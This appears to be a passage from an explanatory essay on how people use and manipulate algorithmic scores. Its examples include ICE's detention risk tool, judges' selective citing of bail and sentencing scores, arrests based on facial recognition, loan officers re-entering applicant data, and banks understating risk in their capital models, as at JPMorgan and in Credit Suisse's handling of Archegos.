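When immigration law doesn't require ICE to detain someone, ICE can detain them, release them on bond or release them on conditions. Koulish and Evans point out that the regulations require ICE to decide case by case, based on danger and flight risk, and they conclude that ICE isn't allowed to detain the whole group as a matter of policy.

NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued ICE on this basis in February 2020. The Intercept reports their figures for ICE's New York office. The tool recommended detention without bond for 53% of people it rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and for 97% from June 2017 to September 2019. The office had departed from the tool's recommendation less than 1% of the time since 2017.

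According to the lawsuit, immigration judges granted bond to about 40% of the detainees who eventually came before them. Judges may have seen evidence that ICE lacked, so some of those detentions may not have been mistakes when ICE made them. But an office that was really considering each person would surely have released more than a handful of these people itself. In 2020, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the New York office's practice, a provisional order that courts grant only when plaintiffs show they are likely to win.

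Detainees had little chance of finding the problem. They had no lawyer when ICE made its initial decision and could not submit evidence. ICE gave them a form with its decision to detain them, but not their risk levels or the tool's recommendation. Evans and Koulish found that immigration judges didn't see the score either, so ICE's lawyers never had to defend it in court.

### The tool after 2020

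ICE was still using the tool in 2023, but a June 2024 report by the department's inspector general, summarised in HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, found that officers had skipped it for 33% of the people detained in fiscal year 2023. The New York office had completed every required assessment, but the Houston office had completed only 31%, and officers there said each office could "do things their way". The office that oversaw the tool had disbanded in January 2017, five months before the release option was removed, and ICE had never replaced that office.

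The inspector general was worried that ICE was too lenient. Over two years, it had released 3% of the people whom the tool recommended detaining, usually without an adequate written reason. Nearly all of those released (11,608 of 11,754) had a high flight-risk rating. If the entry date still carried as many points as in 2015, that rating may often have meant little more than a recent arrival. An auditor who accepts such ratings without question will treat releases as risky when officers may only have been using their judgement.

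ICE agreed to the inspector general's recommendations that it write a formal policy for the tool and put an office in charge of it. The inspector general has closed the first recommendation but lists the second as open. ICE's agreement suggests that it meant to keep the tool, but doesn't show how officers used it in 2025 and 2026.

### Whether a government may do this

Elected governments are entitled to set detention policy within the law. Congress gave ICE discretion over these cases, and a president who campaigned on stricter enforcement has a better claim to decide how ICE uses that discretion than the designers of a points system. The 2017 edit followed a published executive order, and the department confirmed the change when journalists asked. Evans and Koulish accept that changing the algorithm is not inherently wrong.

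This is a good defence of a strict policy, but not of presenting that policy as a finding about a person. If ICE announces that it will detain everybody who entered after a certain date, voters can object and a court can compare the rule with the statute. When the same rule takes the form of 14 flight-risk points, the supervisor sees a high flight risk and doesn't have to look at what produced it. Hausman suggests that agencies make such policy changes as openly as any others. Openness wouldn't make a blanket policy lawful where the law requires individual decisions, but people could at least challenge it.

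The 2015 edit was in one respect worse than the cruder one in 2017, because it made the detention of low-risk people harder to detect. After June 2017, the tool still rated many people as low risk while recommending that ICE detain them, so researchers and lawyers could count them. The 2015 edit changed the ratings themselves, so that a recent arrival with a family, a home and no criminal record could no longer get a low flight-risk rating. In ICE's data, their detention looks like a response to risk.

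## Citing the score when it agrees: judges and police

ICE could edit its tool until officers stopped disagreeing with it. Judges in US criminal courts usually can't edit theirs, but they have less need to because they can ignore it. Garrett and Monahan point out in *Judging Risk* (2020) that states have made these tools advisory, so their effect depends a lot on who uses them. This leaves room for selective adherence, in which a judge cites the score as a reason when it matches the judge's own view. That makes the score look more influential than it was.

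### How the score enters a bail hearing

A bail hearing takes place within days of an arrest and rarely lasts more than a few minutes. The judge has to predict whether the defendant, if released, would return for trial and whether they would be arrested again before then. The judge can then keep them in jail or release them, either on conditions such as bail money or electronic monitoring or on a promise to return. Before the hearing, a pretrial officer looks up the defendant's criminal record, often interviews them about things like work and housing, and enters this information into software that compares the case with many earlier ones. In court, the officer presents the resulting score, the prosecutor and the public defender each argue for an outcome, and the judge comments on the case and rules.

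*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) draws on interviews with 27 of the 61 judges who ran such hearings in four large urban courts, interviews with 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and 50 hours of observation in one of the courts. Esthappan concludes that judges cited scores to justify punitive decisions when this eased the pressures on them, and otherwise ignored the scores.

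Some of the pressure was bureaucratic. Judges had long lists of cases and little information about each, and one received the reports only as the case was being called. Another judge said he normally wanted to know why a score was high before accepting it, but he went straight to the score when he hadn't had time to read the file. The score may well have informed his decisions in those hearings, since he had little else to go on.

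The law also gave judges two conflicting duties, to impose the least restrictive conditions and to protect the public. Many used the seriousness of the charge to decide when to believe the score. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score rested on a long criminal history. In a hearing that Esthappan watched, a public defender cited a low score to argue for release, and Garcia interrupted to order detention. The case involved a gun with an extended magazine, and the tool did not account for weapons. Another judge advised using the tool for anybody you were going to release anyway, because it was more accurate than your gut. For everyone else, the judge compared the tool's recommendations to the lines on a road, which you sometimes have to cross. A judge who followed this advice would rely on the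 tool mainly in cases where it was unlikely to change the outcome.

Judges faced political pressure from voters and newspapers. Those in two of the four counties stood for re-election, and several feared releasing someone who would go on to hurt somebody. Newspapers would not report on a harmless person who spent three months in jail. At most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge began by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite the" score and gave their own brief reason.

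These accounts are better evidence that judges use scores selectively than that they mainly use them to excuse harshness. The judge who spoke most openly about using a score as cover used it to justify leniency. When a victim wanted someone locked up, he would sometimes say that the score and the statute guided him. Garcia's detention order went against the score. A better argument for Esthappan's conclusion is that a judge takes a political risk by releasing someone with a high score, but almost none by detaining someone with a low score. Scores could therefore push decisions towards detention even if judges cited them equally often in both directions. Esthappan's study did not measure outcomes, so it cannot show whether this happened.

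### What happened to release rates and sentences

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in 2011, with a presumption that courts would release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring bail money. According to a brief by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac for the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of these defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. The median judge overruled the presumption about two-thirds of the time. Stevenson's longer evaluation, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that even the initial change in how judges set bail faded as they returned to their old habits.

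Judges may also have shown leniency selectively. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites research finding that Kentucky judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so the tool widened the racial gap in releases. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends, so the finding of a wider gap seems to depend on the method.

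The recommendations still had some effect. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which Kentucky judges received them with cases in which they did not, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, a plain-language account of how Kentucky judges set bail, notes that decisions changed even where the algorithm's predictions did not, so the judges had apparently learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge, who can point to it if the defendant reoffends.

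If that is right, using a recommendation as cover and being influenced by it can be the same thing. Imagine a judge who thinks a defendant is probably harmless but fears the headlines if she is wrong. A recommendation to release doesn't change what she believes about the defendant, but it gives her enough cover to order release. She would have decided differently without it, so by the counterfactual test it informed her decision.

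Virginia uses risk assessment at sentencing. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal Judicature, the state adopted the tool after abolishing parole in 1994, to keep nonviolent offenders out of prison and so offset longer stays for violent ones. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool but systematically departed from its recommendations, and that neither public safety nor incarceration rates detectably improved. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores, although judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

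Some of the Virginia judges' departures from the tool look principled. Young people reoffend more, so following the tool would have lengthened their sentences, and judges often declined to follow it. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he is less to blame because he is young. Pruss also reports from the same research that Black defendants received harsher sentences than others with the same score, which is harder to justify.

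### Overrides in one city

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The study, mentioned earlier, covers 62 judges and 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest.

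Judges released 54% of the people the tool recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Since the tool recommended release in about 84% of cases, the two kinds of override were about equally common, at 9% and 10% of all cases. Judges may not have intended some of the detentions that went against the tool's recommendation, because Angelova and colleagues also count people as detained if they couldn't pay their bail.

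Overall, the judges did what the tool recommended 82% of the time. This doesn't show that they deferred to it, because a judge who released everybody without looking at the tool would have agreed with it 84% of the time. Surveys have the same problem. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. Many of them could truthfully say this even if the tool had never changed their decisions.

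The threshold gives a better measure of influence. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention, so judges were clearly responding to something in the assessment. The score on the judge's report also changed from 5 to 6 at that point, so we can't tell from the drop whether they were responding to the score or the recommendation.

Lopsided overrides can also come from a reasonable disagreement about where to set the cut-off for release, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm rates least risky. A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking but prefers a stricter cut-off would do exactly as well as the algorithm on this test, while one who disagrees about which people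 are dangerous could do better or worse.

The comparison requires an estimate of how many of the people in jail would have missed court or been arrested if the judge had released them. Cases reached judges more or less at random within a shift, so the most lenient judges' cases can be used to make that estimate. If a judge releases nearly everybody below some score, the misconduct rate among those released is close to the rate for everyone below that score. Where no judge was that lenient, Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from the trend across judges.

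On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the rest and for similar-looking defendants, which supports the earlier suggestion that they used additional information better. An unexplained override is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, though in this city it was usually a mistake.

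Some of the mistakes looked like reactions to bad news. After a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct rates. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were also much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely moved. A judge who followed the tool because it was accurate would have had the same reason to follow it in any other month.

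In the randomised trial of a bail score described earlier, Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave the report to a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, in about half of 1,891 cases. The report had no overall effect, but it seemed to make the judge stricter with men it rated risky and less harsh towards women whatever their risk level. Imai and colleagues treat this difference as suggestive. If it holds up, the judge responded to the same tool differently depending on the defendant's sex, as selective adherence predicts.

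### Experiments on selective adherence

Court records rarely show what a judge thought before seeing the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tried to avoid this problem by running experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided on teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The experimenters varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background to test whether participants followed a prediction more readily when it fitted a stereotype.

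The first experiment, with 605 people, tested only for excessive trust in algorithms and found none. In the second, 904 participants followed the algorithm's advice more often when it matched a stereotype, but the effect was just as large when the advice came from a human expert. The third repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, and the effect didn't appear.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a scandal shortly before the third experiment had made the civil servants more careful. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. That may be right, but civil servants could also be less prone to the bias in general, or the second experiment's result could have been a fluke. Finding the bias once in two attempts is weak evidence that people generally have it. The second experiment also suggests that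 the problem, where it exists, isn't limited to algorithms. People who cite a score when it suits them would probably treat a psychologist's report the same way.

### Judges who ignore the tool and officials who welcome it

Judges in Pennsylvania mostly did not use their risk assessment tool, even to justify decisions. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges about the tool, which the state had introduced for sentencing in 2020. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. One judge did not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more about the tool than the average judge.

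Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason. Most of the judges wanted more data, and a small majority supported using risk assessment somewhere in the system. But after years of public objections, the state's sentencing commission had removed the score from what judges saw. If a defendant was at low or high risk, the sentencing form showed only the words "Additional Information", to suggest that the judge order a background report. The judges had settled habits about ordering these reports, and nearly half didn't find them useful. The commission's own data showed no change in how often judges ordered them.

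The Pennsylvania tool was useless for justifying decisions for much the same reason that it failed to inform them. Its form showed the words "Additional Information" instead of a score, and a judge can't defend a decision to a reporter by citing that phrase. Selective citation requires a visible score that sounds authoritative, so removing the score also removes one way to deflect criticism. In Pennsylvania, though, removing it left the state paying for a tool that did almost nothing.

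For *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021) conducted six interviews in Wisconsin, mostly with people in the justice system of Eau Claire County, which had adopted a 137-question assessment called COMPAS. The interviewees said it gave them information where they had previously been guessing. One judge's first question about any proposed plea agreement had become whether anybody had done a COMPAS. None of the interviewees described it as protection, although Hartmann and Wenzelburger had expected to find officials using a score to deflect blame.

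They also described cases in which the score seems to have affected the decision. Before COMPAS, prosecutors were reluctant to offer a deferred agreement to someone facing a first felony charge for delivering marijuana, because they couldn't tell serious dealers from everybody else. Once defence lawyers could show a low score, prosecutors became more willing to agree. The score informed these decisions if a high one would have led prosecutors to refuse.

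The interviews are weak evidence that blame doesn't matter. Hartmann and Wenzelburger didn't ask about it directly, and they acknowledge that people may have kept quiet about it. The county also pioneered this approach, and most interviewees had helped decide whether and how to adopt such tools. Someone in that position is unlikely to volunteer that the score is mainly useful as protection from blame when things go wrong. Still, their answers are consistent with what judges told Esthappan about being short of time and information, since someone can use the same score both to learn more and to protect themselves from blame.

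### Whether judges decide before they look at the score

Selective citation is well documented. Judges described it in interviews, and Esthappan heard the two standard phrases in court. The claim that judges decide first and then look for a score to support the decision is an inference, with much weaker evidence.

The timing of judges' decisions doesn't show whether the score informed those decisions or only justified them. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided before the hearing began, so what people said in the courtroom made little difference. But the judges had the pretrial report, which included the score, when they decided.

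Garcia's order to detain the man with the low score is also ambiguous. Perhaps she would have detained him whatever his score, in which case the assessment was irrelevant. Or she may have thought the gun added more risk than his low score could offset. Since the tool didn't account for weapons, either view could be sensible.

The drop in releases at the city's threshold suggests that the assessment changed the outcome for about 14 in every 100 defendants near the threshold, assuming it never pushed a judge in the opposite direction. For the other 86, the judge would have made the same decision on either side of the threshold. In some of those cases, the recommendation agreed with the judge, who could cite it even though it had made no difference, so nobody could identify the 14 from the judges' stated reasons.

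Esthappan suggests analysing courtroom transcripts to link the scores more precisely to decisions. Transcripts would show how often judges mention a score that matches their decision, but not whether the score affected it. To learn that, researchers would have to combine the transcripts with a trial like the one in Dane County. If judges cited low scores when releasing people but released just as many when they saw no score, they would mostly be using the scores to justify decisions they would have made anyway.

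### Arrests based on a face match

Police use of facial recognition has gone wrong in nearly the opposite way. The software compares an image, often a still from a security camera, with a database of mugshots or driving-licence photos, and lists the people who look most similar. An analyst may then choose one. Police departments commonly describe the result as a lead that officers should investigate before they arrest anyone, but in several cases officers have investigated very little.

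Robert Williams's case in Detroit is the best known. In October 2018, a man stole several watches from a shop. The Michigan State Police ran a face search on a still from the shop's video and matched it to an old driving-licence photo of Williams. They described the match in their report as "an investigative lead only". A detective showed a line-up of six photos, including that one, to a security contractor who had watched the same video but had never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams. Police got a warrant, arrested him outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

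The line-up was close to worthless as confirmation, although it looked independent. The software had searched a huge number of photos for someone who resembled the man in the video. If such a search finds an innocent person, he will probably look more like the thief than the other five people in the line-up do, and a witness who compares their faces with the video will tend to repeat the software's mistake. A useful check would have to use evidence other than appearance, such as where Williams was that day. Detroit's police chief at the time said the software, used alone, would misidentify people about 96% of the time.

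Other people have been arrested the way Williams was. In January 2025, the Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by facial recognition without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. It counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States and found that police could have ruled out most of those people with basic steps such as checking an alibi.

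In these cases the match informed the arrest. If the software had found a different man, the detective would have put a different face in the line-up. Police relied too heavily on the match, and the line-up served to justify the arrest. Sometimes the justification didn't mention the match. When Louisiana police sought the arrest of Randal Reid, a Georgia man who said he had never been to Louisiana, the warrant application attributed his identification to a credible source and didn't mention software. Reid spent nearly a week in jail. Stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to what influenced a decision, since a bail judge may cite a score that had no effect and a detective may leave out the match that led to the arrest.

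Newer rules address both problems. Under a June 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The department also agreed to review every case since 2017 in which it had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years. In New Jersey, an appeals court ruled in 2023 that prosecutors had to give the defendant Francisco Arteaga details of how the software worked and how often it made errors. Arteaga could ask for these details only because he knew that police had used the software.

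### Chicago's list of people at risk of violence

The Chicago police's Strategic Subject List gave people scores of up to 500 for their predicted risk of shooting someone or being shot. Officers were supposed to visit those with the highest scores, warn them and offer them help.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation evaluated an early version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List in *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016). The 426 people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names. The researchers suggested that officers had used the list to find suspects after a shooting, so police may have treated a prediction meant to get people help as a reason to arrest them.

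The city's inspector general reviewed the programme in January 2020, two months after the police had shut it down, and criticised the scores as unreliable. The inspector general also said officers hadn't been properly trained to use them, and objected that arrests could count against people even without a conviction. An arrest prompted by the list could therefore raise someone's score.

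## Adjusting inputs and models to pass a limit: lenders and banks

At one large European bank, software accepted or rejected every application for a consumer loan, and nobody in the branch could overrule it. But loan officers typed in the information that the software used. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines how they used this control over the inputs in 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010.

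### Re-entering an applicant's data

The software combined five scores to give each applicant a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The scores covered the applicant's credit bureau record, characteristics such as age, any savings account or earlier loan at the bank, and finances (income, costs, assets and debts). Until the end of 2008, the software rejected anyone with a rating worse than 14. In January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off to 11. An officer whose applicant failed could give up, or change an entry and ask for a new rating.

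Officers had a financial incentive to try again. Their bonus, which could reach 25% of their salary, depended on the loans they made but not on whether borrowers repaid. The average fee for a completed loan was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving a rating by one notch. When the bank tightened the cut-off, it left the officers' targets unchanged.

The bank's official systems kept only the last rating for each application. One little-used system kept all of them, and officers generally didn't know about it. Berg and colleagues used its records to count the attempts:

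| First rating | Average attempts, cut-off at 14 | Average attempts, cut-off at 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

When the cut-off changed, the jump in attempts moved with it. Officers averaged 1.93 rating attempts for applicants whose first rating was 12 when that was a pass, and 2.76 after it became a fail. About 16% of the applications that failed on the first attempt had passed by the last.

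In one case from May 2009, a customer with debts of €23,000 wanted to borrow €4,000. The rating came out at 12, one notch short of passing. The officer raised the customer's recorded monthly income by €50, but the rating still fell short. Cutting the recorded debts to €10,000 was enough to pass. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, got another rejection, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan. The last four attempts took about two minutes.

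Most cases are less blatant, and some retries must have been honest corrections of typing errors. If all of them were, loans that took several attempts should have defaulted about as often as other loans with the same final rating. Under the old cut-off, 12.15% of borrowers whose final rating was exactly at the cut-off after more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those who reached it in one or two. Under the new cut-off, the figures were 10.11% and 7.83%. There was no significant difference away from the cut-off. The first rating also predicted default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not, so the new entries seem to have added little or no information about the borrower.

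The entries that officers changed also fit this explanation. Almost all the improvement came from the applicant's finances, which an officer could alter, rather than from the other four scores. Defaults were more common when officers had reduced debts or costs. They could do this by leaving something out, whereas adding income or assets required documents. A later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), found that the practice was widespread and estimated that it cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

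Loan officers can make a score less reliable without entering anything false. Agarwal and Ben-David studied an experiment in which a bank paid some loan officers by volume. Those officers made 31% more loans, and the default rate rose by 24%, although the approved applicants looked no different in the recorded data. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers had overlooked bad signs that weren't in the data. The bank's default model, which depended partly on officers rejecting applicants who showed such signs, lost its predictive power.

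### How a bank's own estimates set its capital

Banks face a similar temptation. A bank funds its lending with borrowed money, including deposits, and with its owners' money, called capital. Losses come out of capital first, so regulators require a minimum amount. Banks usually want to hold less than regulators want them to, because the owners keep the profits from risky lending while deposit insurance or a government rescue may cover part of the losses.

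Under older international rules, every ordinary company loan needed the same capital, however safe the company was. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, allowed banks to use their own models instead, with a supervisor's approval. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns this into a risk weight. The required capital is then:

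$$\text{capital} = 8\% \times \text{risk weight} \times \text{size of loan}$$

A €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% therefore needs €4 of capital. Halving the weight frees €2, which the bank can use to support another loan.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared German banks' estimates of default risk with actual default rates. Among the loans that banks rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. Banks held about €1.90 of capital for each €100 of unsecured lending in this group, but would have needed €6.10 based on the actual default rate. Across all the loans in the sample under the new model-based approach, the shortfall was €34.7 billion, or 76% of the capital that banks were required to hold against the unsecured part.

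### Low estimates where they save capital

The period covered a recession, so honest estimates might also have turned out too low. To account for this, Behn and colleagues compared estimates from banks lending to the same company in the same year. Supervisors approved each bank's models one loan portfolio at a time, so one bank's estimate could already determine its capital while another's belonged to a portfolio still awaiting approval. The estimated probability that the company would default was 22% to 29% lower when the estimate determined the bank's capital.

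Banks that were short of capital, or that depended more on lending for their income, gave lower estimates for the same company. Estimates for existing customers barely changed when a portfolio came under the new rules, so banks don't seem to have gone back and lowered them, which a supervisor might have noticed. The underestimates were worse for loans made after the reform, perhaps because banks left unfavourable impressions of new borrowers out of the data.

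Low estimates of risk could also result from competition among honest banks. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one whose model is most optimistic may offer the best terms and win the business, so the winning estimates would be too low on average. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but they found that banks charged no less, and often more, for the loans with the lower estimates. A bank that was sincerely too optimistic should have charged less. This suggests that banks knew about the risk, although interest rates were available for only a small subset of companies. Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of outright fraud.

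Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. Large loans there often come from a group of banks, each of which reports its own estimate of the same borrower's risk. They compared the estimates of 15 banks from 2010 to 2013 and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. At the extreme, estimates of the probability of default differed by a percentage point, enough to raise a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third.

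General optimism could lead a bank both to hold less capital and to see less risk, but it shouldn't change much in three years, and the relationship held when Plosser and Santos controlled for lasting differences between banks. The low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on loans they had arranged, which suggests the banks based their prices on something else. However, some of the banks were in a trial period when the estimates didn't yet set their capital, so they had less incentive to understate risk.

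The two studies differ on which loans' risk banks underestimate most. Behn and colleagues found the largest bias for safe borrowers and attributed it to the capital formula, which is steepest there, so a small reduction in reported risk saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found more bias for risky borrowers and attributed it to the same curve, since a bank must reduce reported risk more there to save the same amount. Because this explanation fits either pattern, it is weak evidence of motive. The finding that banks short of capital report lower risk is stronger evidence, because both studies reached it with different data.

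### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

Trading desks usually measure risk with value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period in all but the worst cases. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20. Banks use VaR to set limits for traders and, under the Basel rules, to calculate capital. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) describes research finding that banks' reported trading risk was least informative when the financial system was under stress and accuracy mattered most.

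In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. A US Senate subcommittee investigated the trades. According to its findings, excerpted in Common Dreams (2013), the office's traders, risk staff and analysts frequently attacked the risk measures and proposed changes that would lower the results. Analysts concluded that the existing value-at-risk (VaR) model was too conservative. The bank "hurriedly adopted" a new one in late January 2012, while the office was over its limit.

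The new model cut the office's reported VaR by about half and ended the breach. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's task force blamed a series of operational errors in the model for masking the losses. In one, a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was. Nobody needs to have planned this, because people who want a lower number are less likely to look for mistakes in a model that produces one.

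The old model may have overstated the risk. But the subcommittee found that the bank also dealt with breaches in other ways, largely by ignoring them or raising the limit. Approval for changing how the bank measured risk went up to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*. At the Senate hearing, an official from the bank's regulator agreed that the new measurements should have been a red flag.

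JPMorgan replied that it had never meant its limits to be rigid. Dimon said a breach was supposed to prompt discussion, not force anyone to sell, according to the account of the findings in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. That is a reasonable way to use a limit, and a measure used this way can still inform decisions. But the subcommittee found few emails, messages or calls in which anyone asked whether the trading strategy made sense as the VaR rose. If the old model had stayed in place, the office might have kept trading anyway, but the higher VaR would have given someone another chance to object.

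### How Credit Suisse handled Archegos's breaches

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos Capital Management defaulted in March 2021. Archegos managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune and used borrowed money to bet on a few companies' shares, often through swaps, contracts that paid it the gains on shares it didn't own. The bank held a deposit from Archegos, called margin, to cover possible losses. In 2019 it agreed to lower the standard margin on Archegos's new swaps to 7.5%, from an average of about 20%.

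Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for a committee of the board, describes two limits on what the bank could lose. The limit on potential exposure, a statistical estimate of the loss if Archegos defaulted, was $20 million, but potential exposure had reached $528 million by 24 August 2020. The limit on the loss in a simulated market crash, after subtracting the margin, was $250 million, but the simulated loss had reached $828 million in July.

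Staff had some reason to distrust the first measure, because the bank had changed the calculation in January 2020 and data problems had inflated some figures. Staff therefore relied mainly on the crash simulation. Its "Severe Equity Crash" scenario assumed that shares would fall by 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging ones.

At the end of August, the head of the business's own risk unit, who had previously been the salesperson responsible for Archegos, asked to use a milder scenario, "Bad Week", with falls of 20% and 30%. He argued that a shorter period of stress made sense because Archegos held shares in large companies that were easy to sell, and the bank could end the swaps on any day. He also said the switch would help resolve the breaches. The bank's separate credit-risk department agreed, and used the milder scenario until late February 2021. Even under that scenario, the simulated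 loss on 1 September was still nearly twice the limit.

The bank also encouraged Archegos to bet against the market as a whole. This improved the simulated result because the scenarios moved every share in a market by the same percentage. Suppose a client has bet $5 billion on a few companies and $3 billion against an index. If everything falls by 30%, its $0.9 billion gain on the index offsets most of its $1.5 billion loss on the companies. If the companies fall by half while the index stays flat, it loses $2.5 billion and gains nothing. Archegos's main danger was a fall in its chosen companies alone, so the extra bets improved the simulated result more than they reduced the danger.

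The bank also changed the limits. It moved Archegos's swaps to another of its British companies, mainly as part of a wider reorganisation, but that company also allowed larger simulated losses. During the move, managers approved a temporary increase in the first company's limit, which staff had proposed in response to the breaches, according to a notice from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority. In a January 2021 review, the credit-risk department downgraded Archegos's credit rating but recommended raising its potential-exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million, although the bank's guidance for clients with the new rating was a maximum of $10 million. The bank also doubled the crash limit to $500 million.

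In response to the breaches, traders refused to add to certain positions at the existing margin, and Archegos moved $500 million of hard-to-sell shares elsewhere. But nobody forced Archegos to post enough margin. When a new oversight committee discussed Archegos in September 2020, it set no deadline for fixing the breaches and didn't return to the subject for more than five months.

The bank's own report found no fraud or ill intent. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on Risk.net, advises readers to treat inquiries that companies commission into themselves with some scepticism, but adds that British and American regulators also sharply criticised the business. The bank's report is unflattering too, and the change of scenario would be an odd thing to invent.

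### Choosing among equally accurate credit models

Lenders that use machine learning can also get the result they want by choosing a different model, without changing any applicant's data. Training usually produces many models that are about equally accurate overall but give different results for individuals. If two models are each wrong about 10% of applicants, their results can differ for up to 20%. The two models in the university admissions experiment described earlier gave different scores to 73% of applicants.

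A lender has to choose one of these models on grounds other than accuracy. A good choice might be the model that rejects fewer people from a group that has long been refused credit. But the lender can also pick whichever model looks best on the measure that a regulator or investor will check.

Suppose a lender trains 20 equally accurate models, and each would approve one group of applicants 6 percentage points less often than another group. The lender measures each model's gap on a test sample, with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest of the 20 measured gaps will be about 3.2 points on average. The lender can report that figure truthfully, but the model's gap among new applicants will be about 6 points. In practice, lenders would probably test all 20 models on the same people, so the errors would be correlated and the effect smaller. Some models may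 also have smaller true gaps, and choosing one of those would help. Testing the chosen model on people whose data wasn't used to choose it would show how much of the improvement was real.

An outsider who sees only the model a lender chose can't tell how many others the lender tried or what it was looking for. Berg and colleagues detected the loan officers' retries only because one forgotten system had kept the failed attempts. A lender that deletes its rejected models leaves no such record.

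### Reasons for a refusal

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, or to tell them that they can ask for these reasons. It makes no exception for complicated models. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.

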